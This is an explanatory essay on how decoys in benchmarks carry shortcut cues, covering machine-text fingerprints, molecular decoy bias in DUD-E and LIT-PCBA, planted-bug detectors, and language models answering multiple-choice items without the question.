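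Two models trained on responses from different models can differ in their writing as clearly as the models they learned from. Sun and colleagues trained one copy of a Qwen model on responses from Llama and another on responses from Gemma, and a classifier could tell the copies' writing apart 98.9% of the time. So decoys from an unfamiliar small model may carry the writing habits of a well-known large one.

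### Machine-written and wrong

Nobody in the chatbot experiment labelled responses as right or wrong. If a tester used ChatGPT's responses as genuine solutions and Claude's as decoys, the same classifier would score 99.3%, even if every response from both chatbots were correct.

The fingerprint is still a shortcut cue in that test, because a solver that can detect it could pass without understanding anything. But the detector's success wouldn't show that the decoys are implausible or badly designed. The detector also wouldn't help anyone identify wrong answers elsewhere, since it would reject a correct answer by Claude and accept a wrong one by ChatGPT.

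Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) made a similar argument about early language models in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*. Researchers had hoped that stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, would expose machine-written misinformation. Schuster and colleagues had Grover, a model trained on news, answer questions about CNN articles. Annotators discarded the nonsensical answers and sorted the rest into true and false. A trained classifier labeled 71% of these answers correctly, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label and 56% for using length alone.

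Accuracy rose to 83% when human answers replaced Grover's true ones. In a separate experiment with another model, the classifier detected machine-written additions to news articles with 95% accuracy, even when they made up only 1% of the text. It was much better at detecting machine-written text than false text. Even the 71% accuracy may not come from style alone, because the classifier also had the article and the question and could have detected an answer that didn't fit.

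Schuster and colleagues' conclusion that language models write true and false statements in the same style is too general, because GPT-4's true and false sentences about photo captions were easy to tell apart. The instructions may explain the difference. Grover received the same kind of request every time, and people sorted its answers afterwards, whereas GPT-4 was explicitly asked for a false sentence. If so, a tester would get less conspicuous decoys by keeping a model's failed attempts at the task than by asking it for wrong answers. She would still have to check whether the decoys differed from the correct answers in other ways, such as length.

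Machine wording doesn't show that a machine supplied the ideas. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Value Over Language Model*, give the example of a peer reviewer who finds a gap in a proof and has a language model write the review. An authorship detector would flag the review, although the criticism is the reviewer's own and may be correct.

### Crossing author and label

To find out how much a detector relies on authorship, the tester can vary the author and the label independently. All the numbers in this example are invented. For each of 200 design tasks, an engineer writes one genuine proposal and one decoy, and a language model does the same. The tester trains a detector only on the engineer's genuine proposals and the model's decoys, then applies it to all four kinds of text from tasks outside the training set. It labels these shares "genuine":

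| Author | Genuine proposals | Decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 92% | 80% |
| Language model | 30% | 12% |

The detector was trained on genuine proposals written by the engineer and decoys written by the model. On that pairing, it accepts 92% of the genuine proposals and rejects 88% of the decoys, so its accuracy is 90%. When the model writes the genuine proposals and the engineer writes the decoys, it accepts 30% of the genuine proposals and rejects 20% of the decoys, so its accuracy is 25%. A detector that ignored authorship would do about equally well on both pairings, while one that used only authorship would fall from 90% to 10%.

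Call the first accuracy a and the second b. Averaged over the two labels, the engineer's texts are more likely to be called genuine than the model's by

author effect = a − b = 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65.

Averaged over the two authors, genuine proposals are more likely to be called genuine than decoys by

label effect = a + b − 1 = 0.90 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.15.

The two effects add up to 2a − 1, which is 0.80, the gap between 92% and 12%. Half of each effect counts towards accuracy, so 32.5 of the 40 points above chance come from the author effect and 7.5 from the label effect. The tester should also look at the four shares separately, because the average would hide a cue that worked for only one author. Here the label makes a difference of 12 points among the engineer's texts and 18 among the model's.

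The decoys may contain more cues besides authorship than the small label effect suggests. Authorship predicted the label perfectly during training, so the detector could succeed without learning anything subtler. To look for those cues, the tester should train a second detector on equal numbers of all four kinds of text, so that authorship doesn't help predict the label. If that detector scored well above 50%, having one author reword everything might not be enough to repair the test.

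The design depends on accurate labels. If some of the model's proposals labelled genuine would fail in a flood, the detector may be right to reject them, and the tester would mistake this for reliance on authorship. She also has to keep all four texts for a task on the same side of the split. Schuster and colleagues had human true answers and Grover's true and false ones, but no human false answers, so they couldn't test a detector on the reverse pairing.

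### Whether a solver recognises its own family

A solver can use a fingerprint only if it can recognise one, and studies disagree on whether models can recognise their own writing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises three of them. Panickssery and colleagues found that models can to some extent distinguish their own text from that of people and other models. Davidson and colleagues, using different prompts, found no consistent ability, because the models chose the answer they considered best. Laine and colleagues found that some models performed clearly above chance. Training also seems to matter. According to *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), Ackerman and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama-3-8B could recognise its own text, while the version without chat training did poorly.

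*Know Thyself?* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It tested whether ten models could tell if they had written a given text, and most scored below a 90% baseline, presumably the score for always answering "no". Scoring below that baseline doesn't rule out self-recognition. A model that said "yes" to half of its own texts and to 10% of the others would be right only 86% of the time, despite the 40-point difference between the two rates. The stronger evidence against self-recognition is that the models scored close to the 10% expected from guessing when they had to name the author from the ten candidates.

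A model may still have information about authorship that it doesn't report. *LLM Self-Recognition* describes a classifier that reads a model's activations and can separate the model's own news summaries from human ones, even when the summaries are very short. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it when choosing an answer.

A solver that recognises its own style might also recognise that of other models in its family, since they write alike. Sun and colleagues' classifier identified which of four sizes of Qwen2.5 had written a response only 59.8% of the time, compared with 96.3% for four models from different families. This comparison doesn't test whether a solver can recognise the style of other models in its family.

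Recognition alone wouldn't tell the solver which candidates are decoys. Panickssery and colleagues found that models that were better at recognising their own text also tended to prefer it. If a solver's own family wrote the decoys, this preference would draw it towards wrong answers and understate its ability. If its family wrote the genuine solutions and people wrote the decoys, the same preference would raise its score. A test with mixed authorship could therefore rank solvers from different families unfairly, even if none of them had learned that machine-written candidates tend to be wrong.

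## Molecular decoys and planted program faults

Chemists and programmers also build tests with decoys, but their candidates are molecules and pieces of code, so a detector cannot rely on prose style. It can often still spot the decoys from cues left by how people choose decoy molecules or break working programs.

### How a virtual screen works

Most drugs are small molecules that bind to a protein, called the target. Testing millions of compounds in a laboratory is expensive, so chemists first rank them by computer, a step called virtual screening. In one method, docking, a program tries positions for each molecule (the ligand) in a pocket of the protein and estimates how tightly it would bind.

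To test a screening method, chemists need some molecules that bind to the target, called actives, and many that don't. Because a random molecule rarely binds to a given protein, benchmark makers often take decoys from a chemical library and assume they don't bind. The decoys have to resemble the actives in simple properties such as weight. Ivanov (2026) points out in *In Silico Isomerization Produces Apt Negative Data for VHTS Validation* that if the decoys were much lighter than the actives, a method that picked heavy molecules at random would look highly successful.

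The best-known benchmark of this kind is DUD-E (Directory of Useful Decoys, Enhanced), which has 102 targets, 22,886 actives and over a million decoys. Its makers matched the decoys to the actives on weight, net charge, number of rotatable bonds, number of hydrogen-bond donors and acceptors, and logP, which measures whether a molecule dissolves better in oil than in water. They then kept only the 25% of candidate decoys least similar in structure to the actives, to reduce the risk that a decoy would bind to the target.

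The task context here is the protein, so the partial-input baseline is a classifier that receives the ligand alone.

### Networks that do not need the protein

Chen, Cruz and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance*, trained neural networks on three-dimensional grids of the types and positions of atoms in the protein and docked ligand. They made a ligand-only version by replacing the protein with a single dummy atom. For each target, they trained one network of each kind on half of the actives and 500 decoys, then tested it on the other half and 500 more decoys. Both kinds had an average AUC of 0.98, and the two networks for a target differed by only 0.001 on average.

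They also tested the networks trained with the protein after removing it from the input. The AUC changed by an average of 0.0006, so these networks had barely used the protein. Even when trained on just five actives and five decoys, the ligand-only network had a high AUC for many targets.

These results do not yet show that the decoys are flawed. Each network dealt with a single protein, so the protein was the same in every example and could not help tell candidates apart. The training labels also carry information about the protein, because molecules that fit the same pocket tend to be alike. A ligand-only network could therefore have learned some real chemistry about its target.

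A fairer test uses proteins absent from the network's training data. When Chen and colleagues trained on ten targets and tested on the other 92, the average AUC was 0.80 whether or not the network was given the protein. The ligand-only network had no information about the target protein, yet it scored higher than AutoDock Vina, a docking program that uses the protein and averaged 0.725 on all 102 targets.

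### Similar actives and recognisable decoys

Chen and colleagues distinguish two reasons for this success. Analogue bias means that the actives for one protein, or for related proteins, resemble one another. Decoy bias means that the rules for choosing decoys have made them recognisable. To separate the two, they ran each target's ligand-only network on the molecules of every target. They then repeated the test with different decoys, taking from each of the other 101 proteins the 50 actives that Vina ranked highest for the target being tested.

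| Test target compared with training target | AUC with DUD-E decoys | AUC with other proteins' actives as decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Same protein | 0.983 | 0.927 |
| Protein with a similar function | 0.835 | 0.682 |
| Protein with a different function | 0.618 | 0.500 |

The bottom row gives the clearest evidence of decoy bias. A network trained on one protein's molecules should perform at chance on an unrelated protein, but it scored above chance with the original decoys and fell to chance only with the replacements. Some results were far above the average of 0.618. A network trained on molecules for HIV integrase had an AUC of 0.998 on COMT, an enzyme with a different function and no significant sequence similarity.

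The middle row is harder to interpret because some of the fall from 0.835 to 0.682 may come from harder decoys rather than from the removal of a cue. If the target is a kinase, a common type of enzyme, the replacement decoys include actives for many other kinases, which a network trained on kinases would rank highly.

### The limits of property matching

DUD-E matches decoys to actives on six properties. Both sets have the same distribution of these properties, so a classifier that receives only these properties cannot use them to tell the two sets apart. The sets can still differ in other properties and in the arrangement of their atoms. For example, the original DUD did not match net charge, and other researchers found that charge differed between its actives and decoys. DUD-E added charge to the matched properties, and researchers then reported differences in polar surface area.

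When each property is matched separately, combinations of properties can also still differ between actives and decoys. Suppose half the actives are heavy and oily and the other half light and watery, while half the decoys are heavy and watery and the other half light and oily. Weight and oiliness each have the same distribution in both sets, but together they identify every decoy.

DUD-E matches decoys to actives by molecular weight, but Chen and colleagues cite an analysis by Sieg, Flachsenberg and Rarey (2019) that found the match is poor above 500 daltons. According to *Combatting over-specialization bias in growing chemical databases*, the same analysis concluded more broadly that DUD, DUD-E and a third benchmark, MUV, are all biased because they result from human decisions made for particular purposes.

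The rule that keeps decoys unlike the actives creates a cue of its own. Chemists often describe a molecule by a fingerprint, a list of the structural fragments it contains. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of fragments they share divided by the number that occur in either. *Skill-File-Guided Virtual Screening* (2026) follows DUD-E's principles with explicit limits. A decoy must be within 25 daltons of its active in weight and within 1.0 in logP, with similar limits for bonds, but its Tanimoto similarity to the nearest active must be below 0.35. Any molecule in the library with a similarity of 0.35 or more to another active must therefore be an active itself, and tighter limits on weight would not remove this cue.

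Relaxing the rule would make the labels less reliable, since a molecule that closely resembles an active is more likely to bind. *Generating property-matched decoy molecules using deep learning* describes DeepCoy, a neural network that designs decoys to match the actives' properties more closely. On DUD-E's targets, the average structural similarity between actives and decoys was 0.26 with DeepCoy's decoys and 0.25 with DUD-E's original ones. This suggests that DeepCoy's decoys are no more likely to bind, but also that the dissimilarity cue remains.

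### Looking up the nearest molecule

Analogue bias allows a classifier to succeed by memorising. Wallach and Heifets (2017), in *Most Ligand-Based Classification Benchmarks Reward Memorization Rather than Generalization*, measure how far the nearest training molecule gives away the label of a validation molecule. For a distance d, they find the share of validation molecules that have a training molecule within d, then average this share over values of d from 0 to 1. They do this for each pairing of actives and inactives and combine the results:

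B = (AA − AI) + (II − IA).

The first letter stands for the validation group and the second for the training group, so AI measures how close the validation actives are to the training inactives. B is large when validation molecules lie closer to training molecules with the same label than to those with the other label. If actives and inactives came from the same distribution, AA would equal IA and AI would equal II, apart from sampling error, so B would be zero even with far more inactives than actives.

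A random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) had an average AUC of 0.85 across 560 targets, and its per-target AUC had a correlation of 0.84 with B. The AUC was still 0.78 when the input was little more than atom counts and a few bulk properties, with no information about how the atoms are connected.

Wallach and Heifets suggest that overfitting to benchmarks may explain most of the reported success of ligand-based methods. The correlation is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. If a protein accepts only one kind of molecule, its actives will resemble one another, which raises B, and they will also be easier to predict for legitimate reasons.

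They also examined MUV, whose makers had chosen molecules so that the actives were spread evenly among the inactives on simple features. With a richer fingerprint, AUC again tracked B closely, so balancing MUV on the simple features had not balanced it on the fingerprint.

LIT-PCBA, a benchmark from 2020, uses compounds that were inactive in laboratory tests instead of presumed decoys. Its makers also used the B measure to divide the molecules into training and validation sets. Huang, Knight and Naprienko (2025), in *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark*, nevertheless argue that it rewards memorisation. Their baseline, which has no trained parameters and ignores the protein, scores each validation molecule by its similarity to the closest active molecule in the training set.

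They report enrichment at 1%, which is the proportion of actives in the top 1% of the ranking divided by the proportion in the whole library. A random ranking scores 1. The lookup had a median of 4.15 over the 15 targets, as did two neural networks that encode three-dimensional shape and charge.

The tied medians are weak evidence that the methods perform equally well, because all three come from the same target, MTORC1, on which each method placed just one of the 24 actives in the top 1%. The average enrichments, which are more informative, are 4.35 for the lookup and 4.66 and 5.21 for the networks. This is still a small advantage for much more complicated methods. But an enrichment of 4.35 means that the lookup puts only about 4% of the actives in the top 1%, so the molecules alone are far less useful for identifying actives in LIT-PCBA than in DUD-E.

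DUD-E and LIT-PCBA remain in use. Li, Tian and Zhang (2026), in *CausalBind*, report their main results on both, with extra tests on unfamiliar targets and molecular structures. *Scoring Functions for Protein-Ligand Binding Affinity Prediction Using Structure-based Deep Learning* repeats earlier work's sensible advice to evaluate ligand-only and protein-only models as well.

### Decoys chosen to defeat a detector

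Benchmark makers can search for decoys that a classifier fails to recognise, rather than match a list of properties without checking the result. Zhou, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this in *TopU-LBVS* for 93 targets with compounds recorded as inactive. They looked for sets of decoys in which six physical properties and a structural fingerprint reveal as little as possible about the label. They then trained a random forest on each set and accepted the set only if the AUC was below 0.60.

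When the selected decoys replaced random ones in tests of ten ligand-only models on seven targets, average enrichment at 1% fell from 21.2 to 5.5. The training data and the test actives stayed the same. With 40 decoys for every active, the share of actives in the top 1% of the ranking fell from about 52% to about 13%. Most of the models' apparent skill had come from rejecting molecules that looked nothing like the actives.

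Ligand-only models can still succeed on the full benchmark. A random forest trained on other molecules tested against the same protein reached an enrichment of 9.18, the highest of the ten models. But when the models were trained only on part of the benchmark, none did much better than chance. The best had an enrichment of 1.12 in the top 10% of the ranking, and the random forest scored 0.63.

The contrast suggests that the remaining signal mostly reflects knowledge of what binds to each protein rather than a pattern in how the decoys were chosen. A ligand-based method is supposed to have that knowledge. The evidence isn't conclusive, because about half the targets have fewer than 50 actives, and a detector trained on so few could miss a real cue.

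The score of 0.63 is below chance, probably because of how the data was divided. Zhou and colleagues kept actives with the same core structure together, so the test actives have different cores from the training actives. The decoys, however, were chosen to resemble actives. The training molecule most similar to a test active may therefore often be a decoy, which would mislead a classifier that relies on similarity.

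Ivanov rearranges the atoms of each active into isomers, different molecules with the same formula, so the weights match exactly. For 20 DUD-E targets, the isomers were also closer to the actives in structure than DUD-E's own decoys were. Chemists made the actives, but a program listed the isomers, so a trained classifier might still tell them apart by picking up arrangements that chemists seldom make. Nobody has measured whether these isomers bind, so some of the closest ones could be mislabelled actives.

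### Bugs planted in working programs

Programmers can make decoys by breaking working programs. They might replace one variable with another, change an operator or swap two arguments. For example, a function that should return a rectangle's area might multiply the width by itself. The task context would be the specification, which describes what the program should do, but a bug detector usually doesn't have one.

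He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, trained the model CuBERT on equal numbers of correct functions and functions with a randomly planted variable error. It was nearly perfect on new functions with errors planted in the same way. When they replaced the planted test errors with real ones from GitHub, its recall (the share of bugs it finds) fell by 56%. When they also added correct functions to make bugs as rare as they are in practice, its precision (the share of its warnings that are right) was 3%.

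They then used a test set of 336 real variable errors and 61,539 correct functions to compare training methods. The warning counts below follow from their reported precision and recall.

| Training data | Warnings | Real bugs found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs and as many correct functions | About 3,470 | 119 | 3.4% | 35.4% |
| The same, then planted bugs among many correct functions | 59 | 21 | 35.6% | 6.3% |
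| The same, then real bugs among many correct functions | 71 | 46 | 64.8% | 13.7% |

The low precision in the first row comes mainly from the rarity of bugs. The detector flagged 35% of the buggy functions and about 5% of the correct ones, so its precision would have been about 87% on a test with equal numbers of each. Recall fell because real bugs were harder for this detector to recognise than planted ones. The rarity of bugs doesn't explain that drop, since recall doesn't depend on the number of correct functions.

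The second and third rows differ only in whether the later training used planted or real bugs. Training on real bugs let the detector find more than twice as many, with fewer false alarms. Recall rose even more for wrong operators, from 5.9% to 44.0%. Planted bugs were still useful as a first stage, because a detector trained only on the few hundred real variable errors, among many correct functions, never raised a warning.

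A detector's near-perfect score on planted bugs shows that they are easy to tell from untouched code without a specification, but not that the detector can find the bugs programmers actually make. He and colleagues picked the planted bugs uniformly at random from all possible ones, and many were presumably substitutions that no programmer would make. BugLab, a more sophisticated method of planting bugs, raised another detector's recall on real variable errors from 36% to 51%, but precision remained at about 1%.

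The same problem could arise if a tester asked a language model to write faulty programs, which is another reason to collect a model's failed attempts instead.

### Security flaws that depend on other code

Real faults can also come with shortcut cues. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) examined three data sets used to train programs to find security flaws. Each item is a single function labelled vulnerable or secure. One function divides by a number it receives from elsewhere in the program. The program will crash if that number is zero, but a reader can't tell from the function alone whether other code prevents this.

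Two security researchers inspected 300 functions labelled vulnerable and judged that 151 were. In all 151 cases, they needed to look outside the function to be sure. Yet a classifier given only each function's word counts did about as well as the leading systems.

Risse and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations. The need for outside context isn't enough to prove that, because code can be evidence of a flaw without proving that the flaw exists. For example, a function that divides by an unchecked number is more likely to be vulnerable than one that does no division, and word counts may capture some of that difference.

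The incorrect labels are stronger evidence. On one of the data sets, BigVul, the leading system has an F1 score of 96.5%, which it could reach only by flagging at least 93% of the functions labelled vulnerable. But when the researchers sampled 100 such functions, they found that only 39 were actually vulnerable. The system must therefore be flagging many functions that have no flaw. BigVul's makers labelled every function that a security fix changed as vulnerable, even if the change only kept the rest of the program working or tidied the code.

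An earlier study by Risse and Böhme supports their interpretation with matched pairs, in which leading systems were barely better than chance at telling a buggy function from its repaired version. The two versions share most of their words, so cues that distinguish one kind of function from another help little.

### Candidates that are bad in any context

Some candidates, like the cardboard footbridge, are bad for any task. For example, a program may crash on every input, or a molecule may be too unstable to use. A detector that rejects these candidates without the task context has found a real fault.

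Software researchers distinguish manifest bugs, which someone can report without assuming anything about the surrounding code, from latent bugs, which cause harm only under certain conditions. Manifest bugs belong in benchmarks for code-scanning tools, but they are poor decoys in a test of whether a solver has understood a specification.

Suppose such a test has 100 correct programs and 100 faulty ones, and 40 of the faulty ones crash on every input. A solver that rejects only the programs that crash will be right 70% of the time. If a detector also scores 70%, the tester can't tell from the score whether it has found the crashes or some other cue. She can run all the programs, remove those that always crash and train the detector again. If the detector still beats chance on the rest, crashes were not the only cue.

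Chemists can filter in the same way. Ivanov excluded isomers with triple bonds in rings, which are highly strained, and isomers with peroxide groups, which are highly reactive. Without these filters, a classifier could have rejected many decoys as unstable without learning anything about the protein. But the filters only remove faults that a chemist has thought of.

A safer way to exclude faults of this kind is to use decoys that solve other tasks. For example, a program that correctly returns the smallest number in a list can be a decoy when the specification asks for the largest. Chen and colleagues' replacement decoys are similar, since each is known to bind to some other protein. The ligand-only networks still reached an AUC of 0.927 on the proteins they had trained on, and they could not have done so by rejecting molecules that bind to no protein.

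## Language models prompted without the question

The ligand-only networks, like nearly all the detectors so far, learned from labelled decoys and genuine solutions. A solver taking a test usually has no such examples. To see what a solver could do with the candidates alone, researchers give a language model the options of a multiple-choice question without the question and ask it to choose. They don't train the model for this, so most of its success must come from abilities it already had. Those abilities include recalling many facts and reasoning about the options, so its success is harder to interpret than that of a classifier that counts negations.

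### Four models and three benchmarks

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested four openly available models: Llama-2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and the much smaller Phi-2. They used MMLU, ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a short passage), all with four options per question. Their baseline for comparison, always choosing the most common letter, scores about 25%.

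The models beat this baseline significantly in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 33 percentage points. Larger models tended to do better. The highest score was Llama-2's on HellaSwag, where it chose the right continuation 58.5% of the time without the passage. HellaSwag is the only one of the three benchmarks in which people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the decoys, so Balepur and colleagues suspect that differences in style revealed the right answers.

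The models did have a few labels to learn from, because each prompt began with solved examples, also without their questions: five for MMLU, ten for HellaSwag and up to 25 for ARC. Ten examples are far too few to train a classifier, but they might be enough for a language model to learn that the more natural-sounding continuation is usually right.

### Memory and comparison

The models might have seen the tests during training and remembered the answers. To check, Balepur and colleagues restored the question but removed everything that distinguished the options. They printed the right answer for all four options, left all four blank, or dropped the list, then asked for the letter of the right option. A model could beat the baseline only by remembering the letter. Only one of these trials produced a score above the baseline, and the margin was small.

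Memorising the answer letters is therefore an unlikely explanation. But a model might have memorised the wording of an answer without its letter, in which case it would fail all three versions of the test yet still recognise the right option in a normal list. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out memorisation entirely.

They also asked whether the models judged each option separately or compared it with the others. In a new prompt, the model received one option at a time and had to call it true or false. To make the results comparable with a choice among four, they assumed that the model would guess among the options it had called true. If it accepted two options and one was right, it scored 0.5. If it rejected the right option but accepted another, it scored 0, and if it rejected all four, it scored 0.25.

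On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than with the whole list of options. On HellaSwag, Llama-2 also did worse, but Mixtral and Phi-2 did better. The researchers left out Falcon because its accuracy was very low. They conclude that models often use relations among the options, for example by picking the one even number among odd ones.

That is plausible, but true-or-false verdicts also discard information about confidence. Suppose a model evaluates four options separately and assigns them a 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% chance of being right. It would label all of them false and score 0.25. It would pick the first if prompted to choose from the list, even without using any information about how the options were related. Some of the gap between the two prompts may come from this difference in format.

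### Inferring the missing question

A model can also infer the question from the list of options. Balepur and colleagues asked each model to write a question that fitted the options, then to answer it in a separate prompt with the same options. As a control, they replaced the model's question with a random one from the test. Accuracy was lower with the random question in 11 of 12 cases, so the models got some useful information from their own questions.

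On ARC and MMLU, this two-step method was about as accurate as asking only for a choice. On HellaSwag, it was more accurate for three of the four models. The two methods also tended to succeed on the same items, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.32 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers suggest that models may infer a question implicitly when asked only to choose. However, both prompts contain the options, so a shared odd-one-out cue would also produce this overlap.

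The inferred questions give more direct evidence. The researchers read those from 50 successes and 50 failures by Llama-2 on ARC. In 43 of the successes, one of the options answered the inferred question. Of those 43 questions, 18 (42%) had the same meaning as the original, while none from the failures did. These 18 were worded differently from the originals, which makes it less likely that Llama-2 had memorised the originals.

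Llama-2 could therefore sometimes reconstruct a question from its answers, but it didn't in 32 of its 50 successes. An inferred question that differs from the original might still point towards the right option. To test this, a person with access to Google answered inferred questions from another sample of 100 items. When a question was answerable but didn't match the original, the average score was 0.293, against 0.25 for guessing. The researchers treat this as evidence that the questions were relevant, but with fewer than 100 cases the difference could easily be luck.

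### Reasoning models and their strategies

Newer models can write out their reasoning, called a trace, before they answer. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* uses these traces to study how models choose an answer when the question is missing. It tested 12 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. Each model answered with and without the question, and with and without written reasoning. This time the prompts contained no solved examples and told the model to use any strategy necessary.

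All 12 models beat chance without the question, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. A solver can therefore beat chance on these tests without being shown which options are usually right.

Reasoning improved accuracy in at least 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the model had the question, but in only 15 when it had the options alone. Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet made their reasoning traces longer but hardly changed their accuracy without the question.

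To find out what strategies the models used, one author read 180 traces from ARC, some from successes and some from failures, and sorted their contents. A second author labelled 20 of them independently and agreed in 93% of cases. The categories were:

| Strategy | Example of what a model wrote |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts | It is a universal truth that living things need energy |
| Eliminating false options | Rabbits eat plants, so they can't be eating mice |
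| Naming patterns | Three of the options are non-renewable resources |
| Inferring the question | The question must be about getting reliable results |
| Using a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" of the numbers |

A sixth category, for traces that didn't support the model's answer, was rare. The researchers consider only relying on shallow cues a clear way around the test. The other strategies draw on skills that the questions were meant to measure, or on harder skills.

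When a trace contained a guess at the question, the researchers compared the guess with the original. On ARC, the guess matched in 83% of the successes and 9% of the failures. On MMLU, it matched in 77% and 13%. These rates cover only the traces with a guess, so models didn't necessarily recover the question in 83% of all their ARC successes.

The contrast between successes and failures is also partly inevitable, because a model that has guessed the right question will nearly always choose the right answer. A model can also choose an option first, for some other reason, and then think of a question that the option would answer.

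One trace shows how hard it is to separate an odd-one-out trick from a well-informed inference about school science. The options were oil, coal, trees and aluminium. The model looked for the odd one out and found two candidates, since trees are the only renewable resource and aluminium is the only inorganic one. It chose trees because schools often ask which resource is renewable, and it inferred the question correctly.

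The researchers also used a regression to test which strategies were associated with correct answers. On ARC, traces that used a shallow cue had about half the odds of being right. On MMLU, no strategy had a significant association. The ARC result fits their view that success mostly depends on better methods. But models may resort to shallow cues mainly when they have no better idea, in which case these cues would be associated with failure even if they helped.

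### An item with and without its odd one out

The same study's odd-one-out item shows that a shallow cue can decide an answer. The question is which would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat): a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because it was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. The choice was correct because an engine burns fuel, but the model's reason didn't involve chemistry.

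The researchers then replaced the car engine with a gas stove. A stove also burns fuel, so the question still had a correct answer, but every option could now be found in a kitchen. This time, Gemini chose the glass bottle as the odd one out because it had nothing to do with heating or preserving food.

Gemini's choice changed when the cue cited in its first trace was removed, which is stronger evidence than that trace alone. This is still a single item, and the researchers present it as an illustration. They propose that benchmark makers read traces to find suspicious items, then repair those items using the rules educators follow when writing exams, such as making the options alike in content.

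### How far to trust the traces

A model's written reasoning may not describe the process that produced its answer, so the researchers ran three checks. Models usually gave the same answer whether they answered directly or reasoned first. More than 90% of the time, GPT-5 correctly identified from the written reasoning which option the model had chosen. The researchers also edited 42 ARC items that the models had answered correctly, for instance by duplicating the right answer or replacing an option with "banana". Every time, the models either changed their answer or mentioned the edit.

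These checks make it unlikely that the traces are unrelated to the answers, but a trace can support an answer and still be a justification that the model produced after choosing it. The edits were also easy to notice. A model that comments on a banana listed among scientific purposes might not mention that the right answer is three words longer than the decoys, even if the length influenced its choice.

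The accuracy figures are another reason for caution. In 21 of the 36 combinations, written reasoning didn't improve accuracy when the question was withheld. The researchers suggest that models solve the items in similar ways with and without written reasoning. That may be true, but the result also means that the models often didn't need the written steps to reach their usual accuracy. The traces might accurately describe what the models do silently, or they might just be plausible accounts of it.

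The traces don't rule out memorization either. ARC and MMLU had been public for years when these models were trained, so a model could have recalled a question from its four options. The researchers found no guess that matched the original wording exactly, but they acknowledge that they can't exclude leakage. They call the traces "soft evidence", which seems fair.

### Sorting shortcuts from inferred questions

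*BenchMarker* checks for this distinction automatically. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each choose an answer from the options alone and then guess the original question. GPT-5 then judges whether the guess has the same meaning as the real question. The toolkit reports a shortcut only if the models' majority choice is right and the inferred question doesn't match.

This rule greatly reduces the number of suspicious items. On TruthfulQA, the models chose the correct answer from the options alone in 83% of cases, but the toolkit reported shortcuts in only 6%. In most of the other successes, the models had inferred the question. The toolkit's makers conclude that accuracy without the question, which Chandak and colleagues use as evidence of flaws, overstates how common shortcuts are.

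To validate GPT-5 as the judge, people compared the inferred questions with the originals for 271 items. GPT-5 agreed with them on 82% of items (kappa 0.61), while always answering "no shortcut" would have agreed on 64%. This is reasonable agreement on whether two questions mean the same thing, but it doesn't show that items with matching questions were free of shortcuts, because nobody tested how the models chose their answers.

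The 6% is probably too low. Each model chooses an option before it guesses the question, so it could use a shallow cue to pick the right answer, then guess a question that fits it, and the toolkit would count the item as sound. TruthfulQA's options also tend to make the topic obvious. For example, anyone who reads the two answers about watermelon seeds can guess the question. The answers can still contain other cues, and the six-feature audit found that they did.

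The toolkit's results support this conclusion. The toolkit also checks each item against 19 rules for writing exam questions, one of which forbids convergence cues, where the overlap between options points to the right answer. TruthfulQA was the only one of the toolkit's 12 benchmarks in which such cues were widespread. An item can therefore contain a cue that a student could exploit and still pass the shortcut check if the models also guess the question.

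The rule can also err in the other direction. A model may choose correctly because it recognises that only one option is true, or by luck, and still guess the wrong question. Suppose the models fail to recover the question for half the items in MMLU, and all make the same blind guess on each. They would be right on a quarter of that half, or 12.5% of all items. The toolkit reports shortcuts in 12% of MMLU, so luck alone could explain the figure. It also reports 12% for MMLU-Pro, where the same calculation with ten options gives only 5%. For HellaSwag it reports 31%, more than blind guessing would produce even if the models never recovered a question.

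When the makers removed the items with reported shortcuts from all 12 benchmarks, the ranking of ten models didn't change. This suggests that these items don't favour particular models, at least among those that differ widely in ability. But as with YourBench, an unchanged ranking isn't evidence that the scores are accurate.

### A flaw in the test or part of the skill

Chandak and colleagues treat success without the question as a sign that a benchmark doesn't measure what it should. They would rather have models write their own answers and compare these with a reference answer. There is good reason to do so, because people use multiple-choice scores to judge whether a model can answer questions, and in ordinary use nobody gives it a list that includes the right answer. A model that needs the list to work out the question or rule out wrong answers may be much less useful without one. It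 makes little difference to this argument whether the model found the answer by noticing an odd one out or by reconstructing the question.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* takes the opposing view that success without the question isn't always a flaw. Students with partial knowledge also eliminate options they know to be false, and a science exam is supposed to reward knowing that rabbits don't eat mice. A model that reconstructs the question and then answers it has done more than the exam requires. Treating all such successes as cheating would lead benchmark makers to discard good questions and underestimate the models.

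Both sides agree that some items contain shallow cues and that benchmark makers should remove them. Chandak and colleagues also acknowledge that a solver might not use a cue when it has the question. The two sides disagree mainly about how to treat the remaining successes, and the right treatment depends on what the test is for.

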